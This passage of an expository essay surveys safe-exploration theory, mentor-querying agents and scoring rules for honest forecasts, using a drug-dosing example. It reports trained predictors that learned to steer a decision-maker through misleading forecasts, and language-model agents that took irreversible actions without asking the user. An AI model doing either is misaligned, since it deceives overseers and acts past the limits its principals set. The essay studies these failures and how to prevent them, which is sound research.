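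For this reason, Vignola and colleagues limit their guarantee to policies that can be reached from the starting ones along a continuous path of safe policies. A smaller safety margin can sometimes connect two regions, because everything between them may be within the limit but too close to it to satisfy the larger margin. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues say, the learner would have to start again inside the other region, so someone would already need to know of a safe point there.

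A sudden threshold is more dangerous than a gap because the learner gets no warning to stop. Suppose the system finds harm rates of 0.11 at 7 mg and 0.12 at 7.8 mg, as in the first example, but harm jumps to 0.6 at 7.9 mg. The system certifies 8 mg, badly underestimating its harm rate. Smaller steps help if harm rises steeply over a short range, but with a true jump, some patient must be the first to receive a dose above the threshold. The hospital can limit the damage by giving each new dose to one patient at a time, but if the harm is death, that patient could still die.

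A learner may get a warning by measuring other things besides harm. If the liver can clear at most 8.5 mg of a drug a day, the drug's concentration in the blood is proportional to dose / (8.5 − dose) under a standard formula. Raising the daily dose by 11 percent, from 7 to 7.8 mg, then multiplies the concentration by about 2.4. Blood tests would show this even if the rate of harm had hardly changed. They would not help with a threshold that depends on something nobody has thought to measure.

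A short trial can also miss a threshold. If damage depends on the total amount of the drug a patient has taken, a month at 7 mg may look harmless when a year would not. Rare deaths are just as hard to detect, because the hospital would need to see thousands of patients survive every new dose, not only 6 mg.

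## Asking a mentor to act or advise

Raising a drug's dose in small steps may not reveal a hidden threshold until a patient has crossed it, but a doctor who has used the drug for years may already know where it is. The system could let her decide whenever it is unsure. In learning theory, a mentor is a person or trusted policy that a learner can ask to choose or demonstrate an action.

A learner can usually infer from a mentor's choice that the chosen action is acceptable. If the doctor gives another 6 mg to a patient who is still ill, the system learns that she thinks this dose suits the patient. It can also record the result, but it doesn't find out what 8 mg would have done.

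### Why the doctor never prescribes 8 mg

Suppose the doctor treats many patients who are still ill after 6 mg and never gives any of them 8 mg. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on model A by

P(she never gives 8 mg | A) / P(she never gives 8 mg | B)

If the hospital's rules stop at 6 mg, or if she has never considered a higher dose, both probabilities are 1. The odds between models A and B then stay at 9 to 1 however long the system watches her.

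Now suppose she knows the drug well, so she would never give 8 mg if A were true but would give it to one in ten of these patients if B were true. After 20 patients without an 8 mg dose, the denominator is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the odds on A rise to about 74 to 1.

The system may not know whether she is acting from knowledge or from habit. If it thinks the two equally likely, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56, and the odds rise only to about 16 to 1. Even after thousands of patients, the denominator can't fall below 0.5, so the odds can't exceed 18 to 1. If she was acting from habit and B is true, the system has become more confident in a false belief without learning anything about the drug.

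An 8 mg prescription would be far more informative. If the system were sure that she knew the drug, one such prescription would rule out model A before anyone saw what happened to the patient.

### An advisor who avoids every trap

Kosoy builds this kind of inference into delegative reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor acts, and the agent observes her action and the resulting state. Kosoy involves a person because people already know how to avoid disaster in the tasks they perform, but much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write as a formula.

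The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable, that is, she must never enter a trap. In every state, she must also have a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The world must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must start with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

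The agent keeps a list of hypotheses and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold η. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the true hypothesis is on the list and the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

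In the dosing example, the agent sometimes draws model B and plans to give 8 mg. Under model A the doctor would never give that dose, so the agent delegates. If she gives 8 mg, model A is ruled out. If she gives 6 mg, the odds on B fall by a tenth. Kosoy's agent starts with all hypotheses equally likely, so with η = 0.01 it discards B after the doctor gives 6 mg 44 times in a row. If B is true, the chance of such a run is about 1 percent.

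Each delegation provides at least a minimum amount of information on average, because the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. An agent with N equally likely hypotheses starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so the average number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N / (ηε).

Kosoy proves that the agent performs almost as well as the best policy. Let H be the number of future rounds that the agent effectively cares about. The agent's average regret per round is at most of the order of H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). Making H 10,000 times larger therefore divides the bound on average regret by ten and multiplies the number of delegations by ten. Regret is measured from the first round, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The agent couldn't get this result by always delegating, because even an advisor who acts at random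 meets both conditions in a world without traps.

The guarantee depends on both conditions. If B is true and 8 mg is the best treatment, a doctor who avoids 8 mg out of habit breaks the second condition, and the agent will discard the true model. The first condition allows no chance of a mistake, because the agent checks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is above zero. If every hypothesis allowed for the doctor giving 8 mg by mistake one time in a million, the agent would treat the dose as safe and could give it any number of times.

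An earlier version of the theory required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) replaced that requirement with the two weaker conditions. She also allowed for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, provided that the advisor never leads the agent into one. But she called the weaker requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) reports that Kosoy has since worked out a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not mitigate alone.

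In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result covers only worlds without traps, because one step in the proof leaves out states that the agent can't reach from the start. This objection seems mistaken. The agent can reach traps, so that step doesn't leave them out.

### Deferring when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee after proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. The true world can be any computable one, finite or not, and the mentor's policy can be any on a countable list. Mentee starts with a prior over worlds and another over mentor policies, each with a finite amount of uncertainty.

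In each round, Mentee either defers to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn. If w is the probability of some combination of world and mentor policy before the mentor acts, and w′ is its probability afterwards, the information gained is

Σ w′ log(w′ / w)

where the sum runs over all combinations. Mentee calculates the expected value of this quantity for stretches of mentoring of every length. The more it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer.

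If the doctor gave one patient 8 mg, the dosing system could expect to gain about 0.06 bits of information from the outcome about which model is true. But once Mentee has learned that the doctor never gives that dose, it expects to learn nothing about 8 mg by deferring to her. If she avoids the dose out of habit, Mentee will eventually stop deferring while the odds are still 9 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, as long as Mentee doesn't keep becoming more farsighted. If that probability were above some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would gain infinite information, but there is only a finite amount to gain. They also prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor would. It accurately predicts the results of both its own policy and the mentor's by then, so it would notice if the mentor's were better.

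Like asymptotic optimality, the second result doesn't count past mistakes. If Mentee has fallen into a trap, it is compared with a mentor in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only safe exploration, not overall safety. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may do something the mentor has never done. For example, a dosing system that started out favouring model B might give 8 mg even though the doctor never did.

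Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 in every round from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both this mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7 percent of steps. The conditions were favourable, since the mentor never made a mistake about a trap and Mentee's list of possible mentor policies included the real one.

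### When an agent can't stop asking

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both keep probabilities for whole models of the world, which is rarely feasible outside simple examples. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for guarantees that don't need such models. In each of T rounds, their agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never observes a payoff, because nobody can see the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened.

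Here regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T rounds minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only the average regret to go to zero, which isn't enough here because even a small fixed risk in every round makes catastrophe almost certain eventually.

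To do without constant help, the agent must be able to apply what the mentor did in one situation to others like it. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For any other situation x′, they assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L for each unit of distance between the two situations. This assumption lets the agent generalize between similar patients, but not between similar doses. If the doctor gave 6 mg to a woman of 50, the agent can infer that 6 mg is probably acceptable for a similar woman of 51, but it can't infer anything about 8 mg for either woman.

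Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that asking the mentor less and less often can be disastrous. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. They divide the interval into many narrow sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. Both actions are safe at the borders, so knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner work out which is safe in the next.

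Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. The agent never asks about at least nine-tenths of the sections, and in those it can only guess. A wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, because local generalization limits how dangerous it can be in such a narrow section. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

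If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as rounds, each mistake is so small that the agent survives with probability at least about 0.61. But for any rate of asking that goes to zero, there is a number of sections in between that makes catastrophe almost certain as T grows, even if the agent knows L and sees every situation in advance.

### Mentors whose policy can be learned

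The mentor in this construction follows a policy without any pattern, which a real doctor is unlikely to do. She might give 6 mg to patients whose kidney function is above some cutoff and 4 mg to everyone else. If she would give one patient 6 mg, she would also give it to anyone with better kidney function, so the learner can often infer from her answer about one patient what she would do for another.

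The VC dimension of a class of policies measures how varied the class is. It is the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of two actions. It is 1 for the cutoff policies but grows without limit in the construction with narrow sections. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent knows a class with finite VC dimension that contains its mentor's policy, it can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The situations must also not be too concentrated on a few awkward cases. If an adversary can choose every situation, they instead require the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

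The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her answers. In each round, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and checks which action that policy recommends. It then looks at the unfamiliar situations in which it asked the mentor and she took that action, and finds the one most similar to the present situation. If the two are too different, it asks the mentor for help; otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

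This rule keeps the dosing system from giving 8 mg without asking the doctor. If she has never chosen that dose, the system has no earlier case to compare with, so it asks her whenever a policy recommends 8 mg. It then gives the dose she chooses, whether or not she has a good reason.

### Three steps to high reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to an agent that must also earn reward in a world with infinitely many states, where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but chooses her own actions, so in Heaven or Hell, an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven has a regret of almost T. They prove their result through three successive reductions, each turning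 a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

Plaut and colleagues start from a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer after every round. They convert it into an algorithm that queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, an average of k times over T rounds, and learns only from those rounds. This multiplies the bound on the number of mistakes by T/k.

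The second reduction adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. The agent acts without help only if the relevant earlier situation is within a distance of ε, so local generalization limits the risk from each mistake to Lε. Let n be the number of characteristics that describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues choose

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

The agent then makes at most about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, ignoring logarithms and constants. Multiplying this by Lε gives a total risk of about L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. The number of questions about unfamiliar situations also grows more slowly than T, because each answer also applies to similar situations.

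The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split regret into the reward lost because the agent has reached worse states than the mentor would have, and the reward lost because it acts worse than she would in the states it has reached. The agent never uses payoffs to make decisions, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's path departs from the mentor's, and use them to prove that regret over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the total in the catastrophe problem. Since that total goes to zero, the average regret per round does too.

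In the final result, both regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The proof assumes that the chance of moving from one state to another also satisfies local generalization, and that the agent fully observes the state and knows a learnable class containing the mentor's policy. It doesn't assume that the mentor is optimal or that the agent has any other prior knowledge of the world. Kosoy's bound requires a finite world, in which an agent with enough time could ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues point out that a real agent will probably never be in exactly the same state twice.

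### The cost of many characteristics

If one characteristic is enough to describe patients, the exponent is 3/4. Leaving out constants, the doctor would then answer about 1,000 questions in a hospital with 10,000 patients. With eight characteristics, the exponent is 17/18 and she would answer about 6,000. The hospital would then need 10¹⁸ patients, far more people than have ever lived, before she was asked about only one in ten.

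The number of questions grows so fast because the answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line to within a twentieth of its length, but the same spacing along each side of an eight-dimensional cube takes 10⁸ points. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from existing data, which could make many questions unnecessary. The system could use the hospital's records of how doctors chose doses up to 6 mg to learn their policy for ordinary patients, but it would still need to ask about unusual ones.

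### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The agent must also know which situations are unfamiliar. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably have similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared only their sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description of the spots would place them far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, only a reliable way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones. But they concede that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

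An agent can fail to ask an available mentor for help because it doesn't realise that it needs her. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had language-model agents complete a harmless task, such as cleaning up files, and then start a new session with a memory of it. The earlier experience didn't apply to the new task, which might be changing a payment. An agent without the memory did the same task for comparison. The experiments showed that memory can lead an agent to take an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

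### When the mentor is wrong or absent

A system that asks only about unfamiliar cases sends the doctor the hardest ones. If a combination of illnesses is new to her too, she is least reliable when the system most depends on her. She may also be unreliable when she takes over partway through a treatment she would never have started, even if she is reliable with her own patients. The system could reduce this second danger by writing down its reasons as it goes, so she can follow what it has done.

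A guarantee that the agent will do about as well as its mentor means little if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose a doctor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each decision. Her chance of making 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is about 0.00005. The agent's regret can't be greater than this, even if it causes a catastrophe on the first day. In the paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues reply that anyone using AI where the stakes are high should provide a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." That is a reasonable policy for a new drug, but it doesn't answer the hospital's question about 8 mg.

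Some designs have the mentor veto dangerous actions instead of taking over. Cohen and colleagues say this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger when she sees it, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they think that in complex worlds a mentor may avoid some dangerous plans only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar for her to think of. A doctor who has never considered combining 8 mg with a certain antibiotic would never prescribe the combination, but if the system proposed it, she might see nothing wrong and approve. Letting her choose the treatment is then safer than asking for her approval.

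A mentor may also be unavailable. In the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, an agent that asks about an unfamiliar situation must get the answer before it acts. An agent in a hospital can often wait for a doctor, but a driverless car about to hit something can't wait for a human to take the wheel. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor could learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning, but their model doesn't yet include this. Another approach is Liaw and Plaut's program, which abstains when it is unsure.

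Help after a mistake is enough if someone can undo the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers robots that can get into states from which they can't recover alone, for example by pushing an object off a table, where a person can put it back. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, so a person needs to step in only when the robot requests help, without watching it constantly. Such help would come too late for a patient whose kidney has been destroyed by an 8 mg dose, because a doctor can't restore it.

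An agent may always need its mentor's help, even if the mentor is perfect. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, observe that most research on human help concerns the period in which the agent is still learning. Plaut and colleagues can let the agent ask less and less often because they assume that it sees everything relevant about its situation. If the doctor gives less of the drug to patients who look frail, and the system can't see frailty, two patients may look identical to it but need different doses. It can't learn to tell them apart, however many questions it has already asked.

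### Matching the mentor or finding the best dose

Suppose model B is true, 8 mg is the best treatment for people who are still ill after 6 mg, and the doctor never gives it. An agent that copies her perfectly has zero regret as Plaut and colleagues define it, although many of its patients stay ill when they could have been cured. The agent doesn't need a belief about 8 mg, because it learns only from the doctor's answers and not from patients' outcomes.

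Kosoy's agent aims for the best policy, but it can reach that policy only if the doctor sometimes gives 8 mg when that is the right dose. Mentee can outperform its mentor, as it did on the grid, by finding a more rewarding way to use what it has learned. But it isn't guaranteed to do so, and it can discover the benefits of 8 mg only if the doctor gives that dose or its own beliefs lead it to take the risk.

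Cohen and colleagues defend matching the mentor as the strongest standard they know of that an agent can meet in general worlds without dooming itself. They leave open whether there is a standard between that and asymptotic optimality. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same limit, since it too relies on a mentor to try anything it considers too dangerous. If the mentor never gives 8 mg, the hospital can learn what she knows about that dose only by asking her what she thinks would happen.

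## Getting honest forecasts about actions that will not be taken

The hospital could ask a pharmacologist how likely 8 mg is to cause serious harm, and pay her more the more accurate her forecast is. But her answer influences whether anyone receives the dose. If she calls it too dangerous, nobody will, and the hospital will never find out whether she was right. A similar problem arises with a computer program trained to make accurate predictions if people act on its predictions.

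### How to pay for a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects to earn less from any other report. The log score, for example, pays the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she believes that harm has probability q and reports p, she expects

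q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. The score is never positive, but the hospital can add a fixed fee.

This works as long as her forecast doesn't affect which outcome the hospital sees. Even an honest forecaster expects a higher score when the outcome is easier to predict, so she would like the hospital to choose predictable actions. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can give her a reason to lie. Suppose one treatment cures half of all patients and another cures a quarter. A doctor asks for a forecast of each, chooses whichever looks better and scores only the forecast for that treatment. An honest forecaster expects a score of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If she claims that the better treatment cures only 20 percent, the doctor chooses the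 worse one. She forecasts that one accurately and expects a higher score of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56.

Other scoring rules have the same flaw. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) repeats the example with the Brier score, which penalises squared error, and gets −0.25 for honesty and −0.19 for the lie. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike instead of, say, giving extra points for cures. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule can make a single forecaster strictly prefer honesty about the chosen action while giving her no reason to lie about the others.

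Suppose model B is true, the pharmacologist knows it, and the hospital will give 8 mg to patients who are still ill if she puts the risk at 0.15 or less. If she honestly reports 0.13, the hospital gives the dose and she expects a log score of −0.39. If she reports 0.6, the hospital stays at 6 mg, where the risk is 0.10, and she expects a score of −0.33. She therefore expects a higher score if she gives the hospital a false belief that it will never correct.

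A forecaster can also lie about a treatment that would save lives. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes intensive care patients whose chance of dying is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The forecaster gets the best score by reporting 90 percent without the care and an even higher risk with it. The patients then don't get the care, and her 90 percent forecast is accurate.

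### Giving every action a chance

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studies decision markets, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action. Each expert earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one. In Robin Hanson's original proposal, the market cancels all payments for actions that nobody takes, as Garrabrant's market cancelled the bet on the ten-dollar bill.

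Chen and colleagues show how an expert can exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

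Strict honesty in such a market requires full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability of being taken. Suppose 8 mg has no chance of being taken, and two experts disagree only about whether it is harmless or deadly. Both expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both.

With full support, the hospital can divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If R(a) is the probability of action a and s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for it, the expert expects

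Σₐ R(a) × s(a)/R(a) = Σₐ s(a)

The forecaster can no longer gain by changing the probability that each action is taken, because these probabilities cancel out of her expected score. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to mark, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

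To get honest forecasts, the hospital therefore needs overlap again, but now it applies the importance weights to the forecasters' payments. It would then be giving 8 mg to keep the forecasters honest, even if it didn't need the results.

A very small probability limits the danger to patients but makes the forecaster's possible penalty very large. If the probability of giving 8 mg were one in a million, the hospital would have to multiply her score for that dose by a million. If she had forecast 0.13 and the patient was harmed, her Brier penalty of about 0.76 would become 760,000. She would have to be able to bear this penalty, and to believe that the hospital would really give the dose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker who randomises may end up taking the action it likes least. If that action is catastrophic, the method has the same flaw as epsilon-exploration.

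### Paying for results

The hospital could avoid the random choice by asking an expert to recommend an action, following her recommendation and paying her according to the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out which payments make an expert recommend the action she thinks best. Paying her for accuracy can lead her to recommend a worse action because its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, an honest forecast receives 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

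They solve this by selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose the hospital values results on a scale from 0 to 1 and each share pays that value. The price rises steadily from 0 for the first share to 1 for the hundredth. An expert who thinks 8 mg is worth 0.7 on average buys about 70 shares and expects a profit of about 24.5. If she thinks 6 mg is worth 0.6, she would expect only about 18 from recommending it. So she recommends 8 mg, and the number of shares she buys reveals her estimate.

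But if she recommends 6 mg and buys 60 shares, the hospital learns only that she thinks 8 mg is worth no more than 0.6. She might think 8 mg is almost as good as 6 mg, or that it would be ruinous. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, even for the dose she recommends, no such payment can strictly reward honesty about anything in the outcome forecast beyond its expected value. If that value is 0.7, for example, the payment can't strictly reward her for also reporting a small risk of death. Hudson adds that this method requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome, which may be difficult.

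Boeken and colleagues show how to get a full forecast for the recommended action. If the hospital knows that the values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, it can add an accuracy bonus of at most Δ, which is too small to make recommending a worse action worthwhile. The bonus doesn't extend to untaken actions, because no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about them as long as the hospital always takes the action that looks best.

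### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each for doing better than the others. With two forecasters and the log score, the payment to forecaster 1 is

ln p₁ − ln p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two gave to what happened. Forecaster 2 gets the negative of this, so the payments always add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises both log scores equally, which leaves the difference unchanged, so neither forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards it.

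The hospital also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, it judges each action by the most favourable forecast. Suppose model B is true and the pharmacologist reports 0.6 for 8 mg while a colleague reports 0.13. The hospital gives the dose, and the pharmacologist expects to lose about 0.48 to her colleague. If both report 0.6, either can gain the same amount by reporting the truth instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing her report alone, the hospital takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

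The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Otherwise, judging a dose by its most favourable forecast is dangerous, because one mistaken forecast of 0.14 is enough to make the hospital give 8 mg even if the other forecaster correctly reports 0.6. Hudson shows that with two forecasters the hospital can use the average instead, which here is 0.37. Unequal knowledge also brings back the incentive to steer. If the colleague knows nothing and always reports 0.5, subtracting his score always adds 0.69 to hers, so she again prefers whichever action is easier to predict.

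### Why honesty about the other actions is only weakly rewarded

If the hospital doesn't give 8 mg, the forecasts for that dose aren't scored. Honest forecasts for it don't lower a forecaster's score, but lies usually don't either. Hudson therefore calls the incentive to be honest weak, and notes that it still rules out drastic lies, because a rival could gain by getting the action taken.

Suppose model A is true in the dosing example, so 8 mg harms 60 percent of patients. To expose a false forecast, a rival would have to get the hospital to give the dose by falsely reporting a risk of 0.15. Because that report is so far from the truth, he would profit only if the other forecast were even worse, which means above about 0.95. Any forecast between 0.15 and 0.95 can therefore survive. If the true risk were 0.20, the surviving forecasts would range only from 0.15 to about 0.26. The hospital can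 trust the forecasters that 8 mg is over its limit, but the more dangerous the dose is, the less it can trust the exact number. Forecasts stay below 0.95 because a rival could otherwise profit by persuading the hospital to give the dose.

Hudson also describes a rule that strictly rewards honesty about every action. Whenever the forecasts for some action differ, the decision-maker must take an action on which they differ. A forecaster who lies about 8 mg then causes the hospital to give it, and loses to her honest rival. If all the forecasters know the truth, they all report it, so their forecasts agree and the hospital takes the best action. But real forecasters nearly always differ a little. If two forecasters put the risk of 8 mg at 0.60 and 0.61 and agree about everything else, the rule requires the hospital to give 8 mg. Hudson acknowledges that even slight errors make the choice unrelated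 to what the decision-maker wants.

The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a safer variant, in which the decision-maker chooses at random, but only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew their true risks. The hospital could usually give 6 mg and sometimes 7 mg, and get strictly honest forecasts for both. For 8 mg, it would learn only that the dose is too dangerous to include.

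### Experiments with trained predictors

The same version tests zero-sum scoring in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker was more likely to take actions that looked better. Hudson let the training process take account of how each prediction changed the decision. Ordinary training then produced predictors that steered the decision-maker's choices. They became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy over all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

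In another experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model eliminated the steering faster and more completely than removing the reward for it did. These results are encouraging, but the decision-maker gave each of the eight actions some chance of being taken, so the predictors could learn about all of them from experience. The results were similar when only actions with above-median expected utility could be taken. But an action excluded in one situation could still be taken in another, whereas the hospital never gives 8 mg to anyone.

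*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses joint scoring to decide which outcomes a forecast should cover. A forecast of "serious harm", for example, might combine deaths with injuries that heal. One forecaster proposes a list of outcomes, and a challenger may divide them further. Both lists are scored for simplicity, but if the finer list changes the decision, the challenger gains more than the proposer could have gained from a simpler list. The proposer therefore does best by offering the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision.

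In one test, a program learned to show a judge just enough of a handwritten digit to identify it. It revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge was right more than 98.5 percent of the time. The hospital could use this method without giving anyone 8 mg, because it only needs to notice whether the extra detail changes its mind. But Hudson and colleagues note that the probabilities for actions not taken still can't be checked.

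### When nobody knows how the forecast will be used

These methods assume that the hospital's way of choosing is known. Boeken and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish two ways a forecast can be right. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken once the forecast is made, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the other actions. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the liar's forecast is observationally correct.

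An impossibility result shows that an ordinary scoring rule, applied to the action taken, can't guarantee even observational correctness unless it gives the same score whatever happens. Suppose a hospital chooses a treatment with a 50 percent risk if the forecasts are accurate to within one percentage point, and one with a 10 percent risk otherwise. Under the logarithmic score, an accurate forecaster expects −0.69. If she instead reports 12 percent for the safer treatment, she expects about −0.33, although her forecast for the treatment the patients receive is now wrong. No sensible hospital would behave this way, but the guarantee has to hold for every possible response to the forecasts. The result also covers responses that give every action some chance of being taken, so full support isn't enough unless the hospital also adjusts the scores.

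Boeken and colleagues suggest correcting the score for how hard the outcome was to predict. If the true risk is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier penalty is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). Only the first part is the forecaster's error. The hospital can estimate the second part from the results and subtract it, which removes the advantage of easy cases. The rival's score serves the same purpose in Hudson's method. But estimating p(1 − p) requires at least two patients for each action, so the hospital can't do it for 8 mg.

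### Honest and accurate

Even if the hospital solved the incentive problem completely, two forecasters who had seen only its records and shared the dosing system's prior would both honestly report a risk of 0.55 for 8 mg, whether A or B is true. In Hudson's theorems, honest forecasts are accurate because the forecasters know the truth, but the hospital's forecasters may not. The hospital couldn't use past scores to decide whom to believe, because a forecaster who is sure of A and one who is sure of B make the same predictions for every dose up to 6 mg.

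A pharmacologist who has seen the results of an 8 mg trial run elsewhere already has the evidence and needs only a reason to report it honestly. How the hospital pays her matters less if she can show it those results, because it can then check them itself, and more if her knowledge is hard to put into words.

Sometimes the hospital can test a forecast on an outcome it will observe whatever it decides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice, lists such proxy outcomes among the known ways around the impossibility result. For example, the hospital could ask her to forecast the rate of harm among the slow clearers who will receive 4 mg anyway. Her forecast wouldn't affect their treatment, so an ordinary proper scoring rule would work. The results would also be evidence about 8 mg, as long as the risk depends only on the drug's concentration in the blood.

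## Choosing an action while the danger is still uncertain

Patients who are still ill after 6 mg need treatment now, and the hospital may have to choose a dose for them before it can find out whether model A or model B is true. Choosing carefully won't correct a false belief about 8 mg, but it can limit the harm the belief causes. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and different rules can lead to different doses.

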